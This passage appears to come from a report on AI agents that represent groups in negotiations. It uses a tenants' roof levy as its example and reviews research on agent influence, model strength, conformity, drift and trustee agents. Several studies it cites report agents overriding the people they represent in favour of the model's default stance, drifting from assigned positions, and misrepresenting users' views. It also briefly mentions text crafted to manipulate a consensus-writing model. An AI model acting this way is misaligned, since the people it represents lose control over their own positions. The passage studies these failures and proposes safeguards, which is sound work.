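Here bₖ is the percentage the persona would give to priority k, and gₖ is the percentage in the final budget. If a persona wants 50, 30, 10 and 10 and the group decides on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

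Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later in the round. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large had the least. The other three models didn't differ significantly. Analytical style made no significant difference.

The paper reports the size of these effects from a second experiment, which included 6,000 discussions and five models from Google's Gemini family. The differences for length and cooperativeness in the table are based on the assumption that the effect is the same along the whole scale.

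| Factor | Effect on similarity (percentage points) | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | +0.36 for every 10 words | 3.4, between 5 and 100 words |
| Cooperativeness | −0.34 for every point | 3.1, between 1 and 10 |
| Stating the persona's percentages | +2.45 compared with no numbers | 2.5 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | +2.12 compared with no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking order | +0.44 for every place | 1.8, between first and fifth |
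| Gemini model | Slightly higher for more capable models | 1.3 |
| Analytical style | −0.01 for every point, not significant | 0.1 |

The effects look large compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. Final budgets had an average similarity of 74.99 to the persona's own, compared with 68.77 for budgets from other groups on the same topic, in which the persona had no agent. Taking part therefore raised similarity by 6.22 points, and the difference between very short and very long messages is more than half of that. If the effects add up, an agent with every disadvantage (the shortest messages, full cooperation, no numbers, the first place in the order and the weakest model) would end up at about 68.6, roughly the same as having no agent.

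In the main experiment, agents that stated their persona's true percentages had more influence than those that exaggerated, though among the Gemini models there was no significant difference. This is encouraging, because exaggerating does increase a member's influence when an agent simply averages members' figures. But the agents told to exaggerate were also told to wait until the group had its first draft, so they may have lost some influence by giving their numbers late.

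The result for analytical style is relevant to the worry that Sanders and Young share. In these discussions, a Policy Writer built on a language model didn't favour step-by-step argument over emotional appeals. But a language model also wrote the emotional appeals, in tidy prose, so the experiment doesn't show how such a system would treat a real tenant's rambling complaint.

Simulated personas are good enough for finding factors like these. A real system would use similar agents and a similar Policy Writer, and because the researchers set each factor at random, the differences in influence aren't due to differences between the personas. The experiment can't show how many real people would tell their agents to be long-winded or stubborn, or how they would feel about the result. Even the personas' preferred budgets came from a model. Simulated people may also be too easy to please. When Anthis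 and colleagues first had agents write policies in words, all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest opportunity because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to budgets to create conflict.

All these agents represented individuals. The closest case for the nine households would be a discussion among their own agents, where a household that asked its agent for long, stubborn messages could pull the levy towards its own figure. If every household did this, the advantage would largely cancel out, so the households that lost out would be those that didn't know to ask. In the companion study with 746 people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

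### Stronger models in negotiations

An agent's model seems to matter more in bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four trial markets, each person had an even chance of getting an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the median price was $12. Haiku sold one broken bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same one to the same buyer for $65.

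People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, but uncooperative agents gained influence in the budget discussions. One possible reason is that a buyer can walk away from a stubborn seller, while the Policy Writer has to accommodate everyone. The market was also far smaller, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

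Other experiments support the finding about models. According to *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also reports that, among models from one company, the more capable model had an advantage in either role, mainly because it held out for longer. When models from different companies negotiated, capability alone didn't determine which gained more.

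If the owner's agent runs on a stronger model, the nine households could get a worse deal and still be satisfied with their agent, so surveying them wouldn't reveal the problem. Before the meeting, the association could run practice negotiations with the two models swapped and see how much the levy changes.

Someone can also bias an AI-written consensus statement with text crafted to manipulate the model. Gudiño-Rosero studies this risk. Defences reduce the effect but don't remove it.

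### Remedies before the discussion

Collecting private answers before anyone talks takes little effort and protects against deference. For the levy, it preserves the nine original figures, so the agent can see that 54.40 euros is nobody's independent view. Facilitators have worked this way for decades, for example in the Delphi method, where experts give their estimates separately. Anthis and colleagues also had agents interview their personas privately before every discussion, so they had no discussions without interviews to compare against and couldn't measure how much the interviews helped.

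If the agent treats private answers as final, it ignores anything members learn from the discussion. It can ask them again in private afterwards. If the households return to their original figures, they were probably only being polite to the chair. If they stay near 54.40 euros, the chair may have convinced them, or they may be deferring even in private, so the agent should ask for their reasons.

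Reweighting is a standard correction for non-response in surveys. The agent gives extra weight to members who answered and resemble those who didn't. Suppose the four households that want to pay 0 or 10 euros live in the building's small flats, and only the two that want 10 reply. Counting each of their answers twice gives a mean of 38.89 euros, close to the true 36.67, and brings the median back to 20.

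Reweighting works only if the silent members think like the neighbours who stand in for them. Suppose the small flats belonged instead to the two silent households and to two that answered, one wanting 60 euros and the other 70. Counting those two answers twice would raise the mean to 51.11 and leave the median at 60, making the result worse. Reweighting also gives some households two votes, which is acceptable in an estimate but hard to justify in a binding decision. In a group of nine, it is better to ask the two silent households directly.

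### Remedies during the discussion

Equal limits on message length address the advantage of long messages, but they have to apply to words. Anthis and colleagues allowed each agent only one message per round, and long messages still had more influence. A word limit also doesn't help a household that writes five words when it could have written a hundred, so the association could have the agent interview those members further to expand their answers. Some households need more words than the limit allows, such as one that has to explain how the repairs would affect a disabled child.

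The researchers suggest a looser version, in which each agent has a budget of, say, ten messages and chooses when to speak. They say its effects are untested. This version might favor agents that save their messages for the end, since speaking late increased influence.

Rotating the speaking order should spread that advantage evenly. The experiment shows the order matters, but the researchers didn't compare rotation with a fixed order. With five agents, a full rotation takes five rounds, and speaking last in the final round may give an agent more influence than speaking last in an earlier one, because the final draft comes straight after it. A system that doesn't need a live discussion can avoid the problem by collecting all the messages first. The Policy Writer can then read them in several random orders, and an auditor can check whether the drafts differ.

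If every member's agent uses the same model, no member gains an advantage from having a stronger one. Project Deal gives a rough idea of how large that advantage can be. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, although the items weren't always the same. Instructions would still affect how the agents behave, so members would also need the same default settings for length and cooperativeness.

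Using the same model for all nine agents also has drawbacks. If the model has a default stance on the levy, it will pull them all in the same direction, and no agent built on another model will counteract this. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' descriptions resembled one another before the agents had interacted, and this similarity helped the agents dominate the group. The model may also represent some members less accurately than others, as happened with the Swiss parties. The association should therefore compare the result with one from a different model.

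### Recomputing the position without each member

An auditor can measure a household's influence by removing that household and reapplying the rule. With eight households left, the median is again a range between the two middle figures.

| Household removed | Median (euros) | Mean (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 36.67 |
| One that wants 0 | 20 to 60 | 41.25 |
| One that wants 10 | 20 to 60 | 40.00 |
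| The one that wants 20 | 10 to 60 | 38.75 |
| One that wants 60 | 10 to 20 | 33.75 |
| The one that wants 70 | 10 to 20 | 32.50 |
| The one that wants 100 | 10 to 20 | 28.75 |

The household that wants to pay 100 euros has the most influence on the mean. The median resists exaggeration but is sensitive to who takes part, because no household's figure lies between 20 and 60 euros. Of the 36 ways to remove two households, 16 leave the median at 20 euros, ten raise it to 60, and ten lower it to 10.

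All of this is arithmetic and requires no experiment, but the auditor should start from the private answers. If the auditor instead starts from the opinions the households reached after deferring to the chair, removing the chair leaves eight households that all want 54.40 euros, and the chair appears to have had no influence.

When agents discuss a text or a budget, the auditor has no formula to recalculate, so to measure one agent's influence, the auditor has to rerun the discussion without it. This would be impossible with people, because they remember the first discussion, but agents can start afresh. The outcome will vary a little by chance, so the auditor needs to run the discussion several times both with and without the agent.

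Influence of this kind isn't always a fault. In a vote of five to four, each of the five could have changed the result, and that is how majority rule is supposed to work. The association should worry when the position depends on one household for a reason its members never agreed to, such as that household's longer message or a neighbour's absence.

### Clauses to add to a mandate

The association could add these instructions to any of its mandates for the levy:

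> Ask each household privately for its figure before any discussion and again afterwards. If the two sets of answers lead to different positions, report both to the association before you speak for it. Whenever you state a position, say how many of the nine households answered. If any did not, give the lowest and highest levy your rule could produce for missing answers anywhere from 0 to 120 euros. Do not fill in or reweight missing answers. If the households' agents discuss the levy, use the same model, word limit and settings for all of them, and collect their messages before anyone drafts a text. Tell the association if removing any one household would change the position by more than 5 euros.

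With the nine confirmed figures, the last instruction would produce a warning under both majority rule and averaging. So before its agent spoke to the owner, the association would know how easily its position could have been different.

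## Setting how far the agent may move in discussion

Suppose the tenants' agent has told the meeting that the households would choose 20 euros a month. The owner wants 60, but offers to settle for 30 that evening. Nobody has asked the households about this offer, so what the agent does next depends on how much discretion it has.

### Four degrees of discretion

| Discretion | What the agent does with the offer of 30 euros | Main risk |
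|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | Repeats 20 euros and passes the offer on to the association | The owner withdraws the offer before the households see it |
| A range with limits | Accepts if 30 euros is within the range, and otherwise makes a counter-offer | The owner learns the limit and asks for exactly that |
| Consultation before conceding | Asks the households, then answers | Delay, and members who get tired of replying |
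| Free judgement | Accepts or refuses, depending on what it thinks is good for the households | The agent's judgement replaces theirs |

A range needs a rule for setting its limits, just as the position did. The households would accept at most 15, 15, 25, 25, 40, 80, 80, 90 and 120 euros, so the median is 40. With 40 euros as its upper limit, the agent accepts 30 on the spot. An agent with the consensus mandate, which requires six acceptances, would have to turn down 30 and propose 25. Designers should be careful with limits such as "move by no more than 5 euros", which would let an agent starting from 25 euros accept 30, even though only five households would accept that amount.

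If the agent consults the households, their answer may depend on how it phrases the question. A majority of five prefers 20 euros to 30, but a different majority of five would accept 30, and only the household that wants 20 belongs to both. The agent should therefore ask the households to choose between 30 euros and whatever will happen if they refuse, such as another month of talks or a levy set by the city.

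An agent with free judgement might accept 30 euros because an engineer has just shown that the roof won't survive the winter, or simply because its language model is biased towards figures like 30. The households would have trouble telling which, since the model can generate a convincing justification either way.

A mandate can give the agent more freedom to argue than to commit. In Anthis and colleagues' budget discussions, agents could change the position they argued for, especially if someone disproved a reason given by the person they represented. They could not accept or reject proposals for that person, or attribute to the person a view they hadn't expressed. They could only say what they thought the person would do.

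That last permission is risky in a negotiation. If the agent says the households "would probably be fine with 30", the owner won't offer 25. The problem didn't arise in the experiment, because an AI system wrote the final budget and nobody had to accept it.

### What changes when the agent acts as a trustee

An agent with free judgement is a trustee. To see how AI trustees differ from delegates, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented Americans, and then had four models vote on policies for each of them. The delegate predicted the person's vote, while the trustee weighed short-term against long-term benefits with a formula:

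U(yes) = α × (short-term benefit of yes) + (1 − α) × (long-term benefit of yes)

The formula for "no" is the same, and the trustee votes for whichever option scores higher. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the short term. In a second version, the model estimated benefits for six five-year periods, and the formula gave later periods less weight.

The choice of α can decide the vote. Suppose a trustee for one of the households that want to pay 10 euros scores refusing the owner's offer at 70 in the short term and 30 in the long term, and accepting it at 40 and 80. Then

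U(refuse) = 70α + 30(1 − α) = 30 + 40α

U(accept) = 40α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 40α

The trustee accepts if α is below 0.625 and refuses if it is above. Whoever sets α decides how much this household should care about the future.

The researchers also asked each model to vote without representing anyone, to find its default stance. On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted in line with that default more often than delegates did.

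| Model | Delegate's votes that match the model's default | Trustee's votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

Experts largely agree on five of the topics tested: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. On these topics, trustees usually voted with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, as its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording of the proposal.

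On all five expert topics, every model's default stance matched the experts' view, so the trustees moved towards the default in both sets of policies. The experiment therefore can't show whether they were following the evidence or their own opinion. Telling which would require topics on which the experts agree and the model's default is wrong. Without that test, the results are weak support for having an agent act as a trustee where experts agree and as a delegate elsewhere.

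Trustees also overrode some people much more than others. On contested policies, votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's default stance 19% of the time under a delegate and 62% under a trustee. For Democrats, the match rate fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. If a model's default stance favours long-term investment in buildings, a trustee might overrule the households that want a low levy, which may well be short of money.

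The voters were invented, so nobody could say whether the trustee had served them well. The models are also old, but newer ones won't necessarily do better. On contested policies, switching from delegate to trustee moved the two larger models' votes further towards the default (by 15 and 20 percentage points) than the smaller models' votes (by 13 and 10).

### Drift towards the default stance

Even an agent instructed to act as a delegate may end a discussion with a different position from the one its members gave it. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They set up debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a third agent with no assigned politics, and repeatedly had each agent rate its view from 0 to 10. When the third agent leaned to one side, the opposing partisan moved a long way towards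 it. Partisans also drifted towards the model's bias in debates without the third agent, so pressure from a majority doesn't fully explain the drift.

Those results came from GPT-3.5, but later experiments found similar movement. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Republican agents shifted more than Democratic ones, and agents shifted more when they knew they were making their closing remarks. The end of a transcript is also where an agent is most likely to agree to something, so an auditor should read it especially carefully.

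Some of this movement may come from a general tendency to agree. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) describes 362 debates between agents built on a small Llama model. Nobody told the agents to look for consensus, but after three rounds their final positions had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical. They agreed even more after seven rounds.

Some agents never adopt their assigned position. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents with different personas drafted a constitution, and one of them was supposed to be an adversary. In two of six model families, this agent's proposals were as cooperative as everyone else's before the debate began. An auditor who compared only its first and last messages would wrongly conclude that it had kept to its assigned position.

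### Conformity with other agents

Drift pulls an agent towards the model's own opinion, while conformity pulls it towards the other agents' opinion, whatever that is, even without an argument. The agents that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested saw no arguments, only the percentage of ten peers on the other side, and they switched their answers abruptly once enough peers disagreed. The researchers used 45 questions and ran each combination 30 times. The switching point differed between agents that had started with "yes" and those that had started with "no".

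On factual questions, researchers can tell when conformity leads to a mistake. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), 23 models answered questions alone, then answered again after learning that several peers all favoured a different answer. When the peers were wrong, models abandoned a correct answer 22.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of the time when they had to recall a fact in their own words. The second figure is more worrying for agents in a meeting, because they also write in their own words.

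People conform too. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, participants went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses those experiments as its benchmark and reports that models' conformity depends on who they think their peers are.

Models also differ in how often they give in to the majority. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that did so was 8% for one small Qwen model, 25% for Gemma, 39% for a larger Qwen model and 90% for Llama. A designer should therefore test the model the group plans to use.

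Instructions to be agreeable may add to the problem. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group privately opposed a policy, but their instructions told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". With GPT-4o mini, conformity was between 55% and 65% in groups of 10 to 40 agents. These agents were partly following instructions, but a designer who wants a polite negotiator could easily write similar ones.

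#### When the majority and the default disagree

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, combined conformity and bias in one formula. They simulated groups of 50 agents with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent learned what all the others thought and picked a side. The probability that it picked the first opinion was close to

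P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group, from −1 (everyone holds the second opinion) to 1 (everyone holds the first). β is the pull of the majority, and h is the model's bias, which is positive if the model favours the first opinion. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose each of the nine households has its own agent, and the agents must choose between 20 and 60 euros. Let β be 2 and h be −0.2, a slight bias towards 60. If five agents start at 20 and four at 60, m is 1/9. The next agent to choose picks 20 euros only 41% of the time, compared with 61% if the model had no bias. The majority for 20 euros would probably disappear even though no household had changed its mind. If eight agents start at 20, the next one picks 20 euros 91% of the time, so the majority will probably last a long time despite the bias.

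The real groups behaved in both ways. On one question about gender, groups built on Gemma 3 always ended up on the same side when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started on the other side, nearly every group stayed there. When the researchers added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept that opinion. On renewable energy, however, 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The theory predicts that Gemma groups can get stuck against their own bias on more than 60% of the opinion pairs. For the Gemini and ChatGPT models tested, the figures were 60% and 30%.

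#### What this means for a group's agent

Almost all these agents represented nobody, and many of the models were small or old. Still, an agent that represents a group is in an awkward position. The tenants' agent speaks for nine households, but when the owner's agent and the city's agent both want 60 euros, every other agent in the discussion disagrees with it.

Making the agent more stubborn can also make it less willing to accept good corrections. *Conformity Mitigations* also measured how often models accepted a correct answer from their peers after making a mistake. The remedies lie on a single frontier, so models that resist bad pressure better also tend to accept fewer good corrections. An agent trained to ignore pressure from the owner may therefore also ignore correct objections from the owner's engineer.

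A delegate can avoid much of this trade-off by passing the engineer's report to the households and letting them decide whether the engineer is right.

An auditor can test for both kinds of movement before the meeting. To check for conformity, the auditor can remove the arguments from the other parties' messages, leaving only their positions, and see whether the agent still moves. To check for drift, the auditor can run the same discussion with an agent that has no mandate and note which levy it prefers. If the real agent keeps moving towards that levy whatever the other parties say, the model's default stance is probably the cause.

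### The Deliberative Reason Index

Changing one's mind in a discussion isn't always a fault. People often do it because they have learned something. Political scientists use the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to measure whether a discussion has made a group's reasoning more consistent. Members first rate a list of considerations, usually 20 to 40 statements about the issue, and rank a few policies. For each pair of members, the researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the considerations are, and how similar their rankings of the policies are. They use a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite. The index is

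DRI = 1 − (2/N) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

C stands for a member's considerations and P for their policy preferences. The sum runs over all N pairs of members. A group scores 1 if every pair agrees exactly as much about policies as about considerations.

Suppose three households rank four considerations about the roof and four possible levies of 0, 20, 60 and 100 euros. A and B care most about the state of the roof, while C cares most that the owner should pay. A prefers a levy of 60 euros, then 100, 20 and 0. B also puts 60 first, but then 20, 0 and 100. C wants the levy to be as low as possible. During the discussion, B realises that its worries about the roof are a reason to prefer 100 euros to 20, and adopts A's ranking.

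| Pair | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of levies, before | Gap, before | Similarity of levies, after | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A and C | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| B and C | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The index is 1 − (2/3) × 1.6 = −0.07 before the discussion and 1 − (2/3) × 0.4 = 0.73 afterwards. It rises even though B and C now disagree more about the levy, because their disagreement about the levy now matches their disagreement about the reasons.

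### Flechtner's test of AI deliberation

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) used the index to compare AI agents with people at 12 citizens' assemblies, on subjects from climate policy to town planning. The study consisted of 1,980 runs with five agents each, covering 11 combinations of models, 12 topics and three sets of instructions, with five repeats. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In two thirds of the runs, the agents took the survey before and after two rounds of discussion. In the rest, they took it twice without discussion, which shows how much their answers vary anyway.

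The AI figures for diversity and consistency below come from runs in which the instructions spelled out the norms of good deliberation.

| Measure | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, such as respect and giving reasons (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Diversity before the discussion (average distance between members' survey answers) | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.21 | +0.26 |
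| Change in the DRI | +0.099 | +0.029 |

The agents did about as well as people at being courteous and giving reasons. But they started with about a third as much diversity as people, and their reasoning became only slightly more consistent. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −0.004 to 0.076, so there may have been no gain. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Consistency fell in the discussions of Swiss healthcare reform and of begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Groups that mixed models from different companies started with more diversity, about 9.5, but this was half as much as people had.

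One explanation is that all the agents had the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a pilot of 60 runs with three topics and two models. Software sorted the real participants in each assembly into five clusters by their considerations, and each agent received a description of one cluster's values. This raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level.

The agents' discussions still differed from human ones. In the human assemblies, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and by 0.104 on policies. Among agents with personas, it rose by 0.066 on considerations and hardly changed on policies (−0.008). The DRI didn't improve. Flechtner interprets this as agents adjusting their reasons to fit their conclusions, whereas people do more of the opposite.

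Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation, but that the evidence doesn't justify treating them as deliberators themselves. The criticism also applies to AI representatives, including the stand-in participants of Jarrett and colleagues and the agents on Habermolt. These systems are built on the assumption that an agent can weigh considerations and respond to other people's arguments as the person it represents would.

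### A delegate is not meant to change its mind

How much Flechtner's findings matter for a group's agent depends on how much discretion the agent has. If the households send a delegate to argue for 20 euros and it is still arguing for 20 euros at the end, it has done its job. The agents in the pilot barely changed their policy rankings, which is a failure of deliberation but close to what a delegate should do.

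A change in an agent's reasons is a problem even when the agent is a delegate. The tenants' agent could keep asking for 20 euros while gradually accepting the owner's account of why repairs cost so much. It would then report the correct figure with reasons the households don't hold, and the owner could easily argue that figure down at the next meeting. An auditor should therefore check that the agent still gives the households' reasons as well as their figure.

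The lack of diversity in the main study is less relevant, because those agents had nobody to represent and their similar answers mostly show the models' default stances. The pilot suggests that describing whom an agent represents can fix this, and may even overcorrect. The pilot's agents differed from one another more than real people do, possibly because a profile of a cluster's defining values leaves out much of what its members share with everyone else. These agents were also closer to group representatives than most, since each stood for a cluster of real participants.

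The criticism is much stronger for trustees. A trustee has to change its position when, and only when, there is a good reason, and neither Flechtner's results nor the conformity experiments suggest that agents do this reliably. The pilot was small, and better instructions might produce better results. Until someone demonstrates that, an association shouldn't let an agent concede anything important on its own judgement.

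The criticism also applies to groups that want to learn from a discussion. The household that prefers 10 euros might change its mind if it heard the engineer, but it won't know what the engineer said if it sends an agent and never reads the transcript.

### How people feel about being represented

In the study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people each tried three ways of dividing a budget, in random order and on different topics. They were most satisfied when they spoke for themselves, less satisfied when an agent represented them, and least satisfied when a single AI system wrote the policy.

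Perceived fairness followed a different pattern. Participants rated how consistent, unbiased and ethical each process was, and how much influence they had. They rated being represented as clearly fairer than the single system, by 0.25 standard deviations. The difference between being represented and speaking for oneself was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12). Members of an association might likewise consider their agent fair and still wish they had taken part in the discussion themselves.

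Participants also divided the budget on their own before and after each process. Their answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and by 13.9 when they followed their agent's discussion. Nobody answered twice without a discussion in between, so part of this movement may be inconsistency. But if most of it reflects real changes of view, people learn nearly as much from following a discussion as from joining it. Their agent, however, was still working from an interview it had conducted before the discussion.

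The researchers randomly varied how cooperative each agent was. People with less cooperative agents, which pushed harder for their preferences, were more inclined to prefer being represented over speaking for themselves. One participant had a different experience, saying that the agent "was steamrolled". But the people with less cooperative agents also thought more highly of the single AI system relative to speaking for themselves, even though their agent took no part in either, so some of the effect may be chance.

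Participants also said whether they wanted an agent to "maintain and defend" their opinions as new information came up, or to "learn and adapt" them. Anthis and colleagues plot the answers but draw no conclusion from them. The result for assertive agents suggests that people like an agent that defends them, but it doesn't show what they would want after hearing a good counterargument. An association can ask its own members this question before it writes the mandate, preferably with an example such as the engineer's report.

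The other discussants in the study were all AI agents. Participants who spoke for themselves joined a discussion with four agents playing invented people, and some found it hard to keep up. Participants were evenly split when they compared being represented with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried. Satisfaction might be quite different at a real meeting, where neighbours can thank one another, get angry or socialise afterwards.

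### Clauses to add to a mandate

For the levy, the safest combination is to let the agent argue freely and require it to consult the households before it concedes anything. The association could add these instructions to the majority mandate:

> Your position is 20 euros a month. You may change your arguments, but not this figure. Give the households' own reasons as well as any others. Refuse any levy above 40 euros, because at least five households have said they would not accept it. Do not reveal this limit. Take any other offer to all nine households, with the reasons for it and what will happen if they refuse. Accept it only if at least five vote for it by the deadline. Silence does not count as a vote. Until then, do not say or suggest that the households would accept it. If someone presents new evidence, send it to the households. Do not treat agreement among the other parties as evidence.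 After each meeting, give the association a list of every point you conceded and the argument that persuaded you.

Under these instructions, the agent would bring the owner's offer of 30 euros to the households that evening. The four that want a high levy would probably vote for it and the four that want 10 euros or less would probably vote against it, so the household that wants 20 would decide.

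## Updating the mandate when members change their minds

The household that wants to pay 20 euros a month is in the middle of the group, so the majority view depends on it. Suppose in April it reads the engineer's report and decides it would rather pay 60. The tenants' agent relies on the figures the households confirmed on 3 March, so it still tells the owner that a majority prefers 20 euros, which is no longer true.

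### Four reasons a report goes out of date

| What happened | Example | Correction | Were earlier reports wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members changed their minds | The household that wanted 20 euros now wants 60 | Record the new figure with its date and apply the rule again | No |
| The membership changed | A household moves out and new tenants move in | Delete the old entry, ask the new tenants and apply the rule again | No |
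| The question changed | The engineer finds that the roof beams are rotten too | Set aside all the old figures and ask everyone again | No, but they answered a different question |
| The agent was wrong from the start | The agent recorded 60 euros for a household that said 20 | Restore the real answer, recheck every statement that relied on the wrong one and tell whoever heard it | Yes |

If a household says 60 euros and the record says 20, the household may have changed its mind, or the agent may have misheard it in March. The agent should therefore keep each answer in the member's own words, with its date. Low and colleagues also suggest asking people, whenever they make a correction, whether the agent misunderstood them or they changed their minds.

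### How each rule responds to a change

Suppose the household that moved from 20 to 60 euros now accepts anything from 20 to 80 euros, like the other two households that want 60.

| Rule | Position before (euros) | Position after (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view (median) | 20 | 60 |
| Consensus (at least six acceptances) | 25 | 25 |
| Compromise (mean) | 36.67 | 41.11 |
| Median with eight fixed amounts | 40 | 50 |

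When one of n members changes its figure by Δ, the mean moves by Δ/n, which here is 40/9 ≈ 4.44 euros. The median moves across the whole gap between the two camps. The consensus stays at 25 euros because the household that changed its figure accepted that amount before and still does. The same six households accept it, and no other amount has more than five acceptances.

Other changes have the opposite pattern. If the household that wants 100 euros loses a job and now wants 30, the mean falls to 28.89 euros, but the median stays at 20. And if one of the households that want 10 euros lowers its limit from 25 to 24, no amount is acceptable to six households, so the consensus disappears. An association that asked only for preferred levies when it updated the mandate would miss this last change, because nobody's preferred levy has changed.

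### Telling a change of mind from noise

People also answer the same question differently for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the questions over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were less consistent when the choice involved more trade-offs.

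Noise of this size is a serious problem for a narrow majority. Suppose the households prefer 20 euros to 60 by five to four, and in a second survey each has a 10% chance of giving the opposite answer by accident. The second survey would show a majority for 60 euros about 29% of the time, even though nobody had changed their mind. If the association acted only after two surveys in a row showed the new majority, it would act by mistake about 9% of the time. Households may answer more consistently about their own bills than volunteers do about imaginary patients, but the levy also involves trade-offs.

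Some participants in the kidney study came to rely more on the factor they considered most important. They might have been getting tired, or they might have worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. An agent should likewise ask why when a household gives a new figure. It has good reason to update the record if the answer is "We read the engineer's report," but should ask another question if the answer is "I suppose 60 is fine."

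### Habermolt follows every change

One approach is to update the group's position whenever a member's view changes. On Habermolt, the website where people's agents deliberate in their absence, users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the platform immediately recalculates the winning statement. Deliberations have no rounds and stay open unless their creator closes them, so the consensus is provisional.

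New statements make this harder, because the Schulze method needs a complete ranking from every agent. A new statement is placed in the middle of an absent agent's ranking until that agent's next scheduled check, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting position. Across a group, this can produce a winner that almost nobody has considered, even though the placement seems reasonable for a single ranking.

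Suppose eight households' agents are split four to four between the statements "20 euros" and "60 euros". A ninth household's agent joins, adds "let the city decide" and ranks it first. The platform places the new statement between the other two in all eight existing rankings. The new statement then beats "20 euros" by five to four, because its author and the four agents that prefer "60 euros" all rank it higher, and it beats "60 euros" by the same margin. It wins even though eight of the nine agents have never looked at it. An association that uses this method should treat a new statement as a proposal until most members have ranked it themselves.

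#### Few users revise anything

Continuous updating only helps if people report when they change their minds. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt, only 8 had revised one. Low and Duys write that they designed revision as an afterthought and later decided it was the part they should care about most. They suspect people don't check their agents because the deliberations don't decide anything. Tenants who will have to pay the levy have a better reason to check, though nobody has tested whether they would.

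The platform sends users a weekly email about one thing their agent has done. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with the agent's memory of the user and picks the action most likely to misrepresent them. This could catch an agent that acts inconsistently with its memory, but it can't detect that the memory is out of date, because the model has nothing newer to compare it with.

When users did make corrections, these mostly changed the agent's memory, which affected what it would write in future but not the opinions it had already given in similar deliberations. The user would have to find and fix each of those by hand, which takes longer the more active the agent has been. The platform also couldn't distinguish a corrected error from a change of mind, so it couldn't have identified which old opinions needed fixing. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate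 entries and recording which ones each opinion relied on. This approach would also suit the tenants' agent, but it is untested.

Even users who complained didn't always get what they wanted. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agent what was wrong with an opinion. Users typically complained that the opinion overstated their view, left out another side of it or used jargon. Three of the exchanges ended without a saved revision. In one, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its new draft but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

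### Reasons to keep a position stable

The owner can't hire a roofer if the households' position might change that evening. Continuous updating also rewards pressure on individual members. If the agent reports the median in real time, the owner can raise it to 60 euros by persuading only the household that wants 20, perhaps the night before the meeting.

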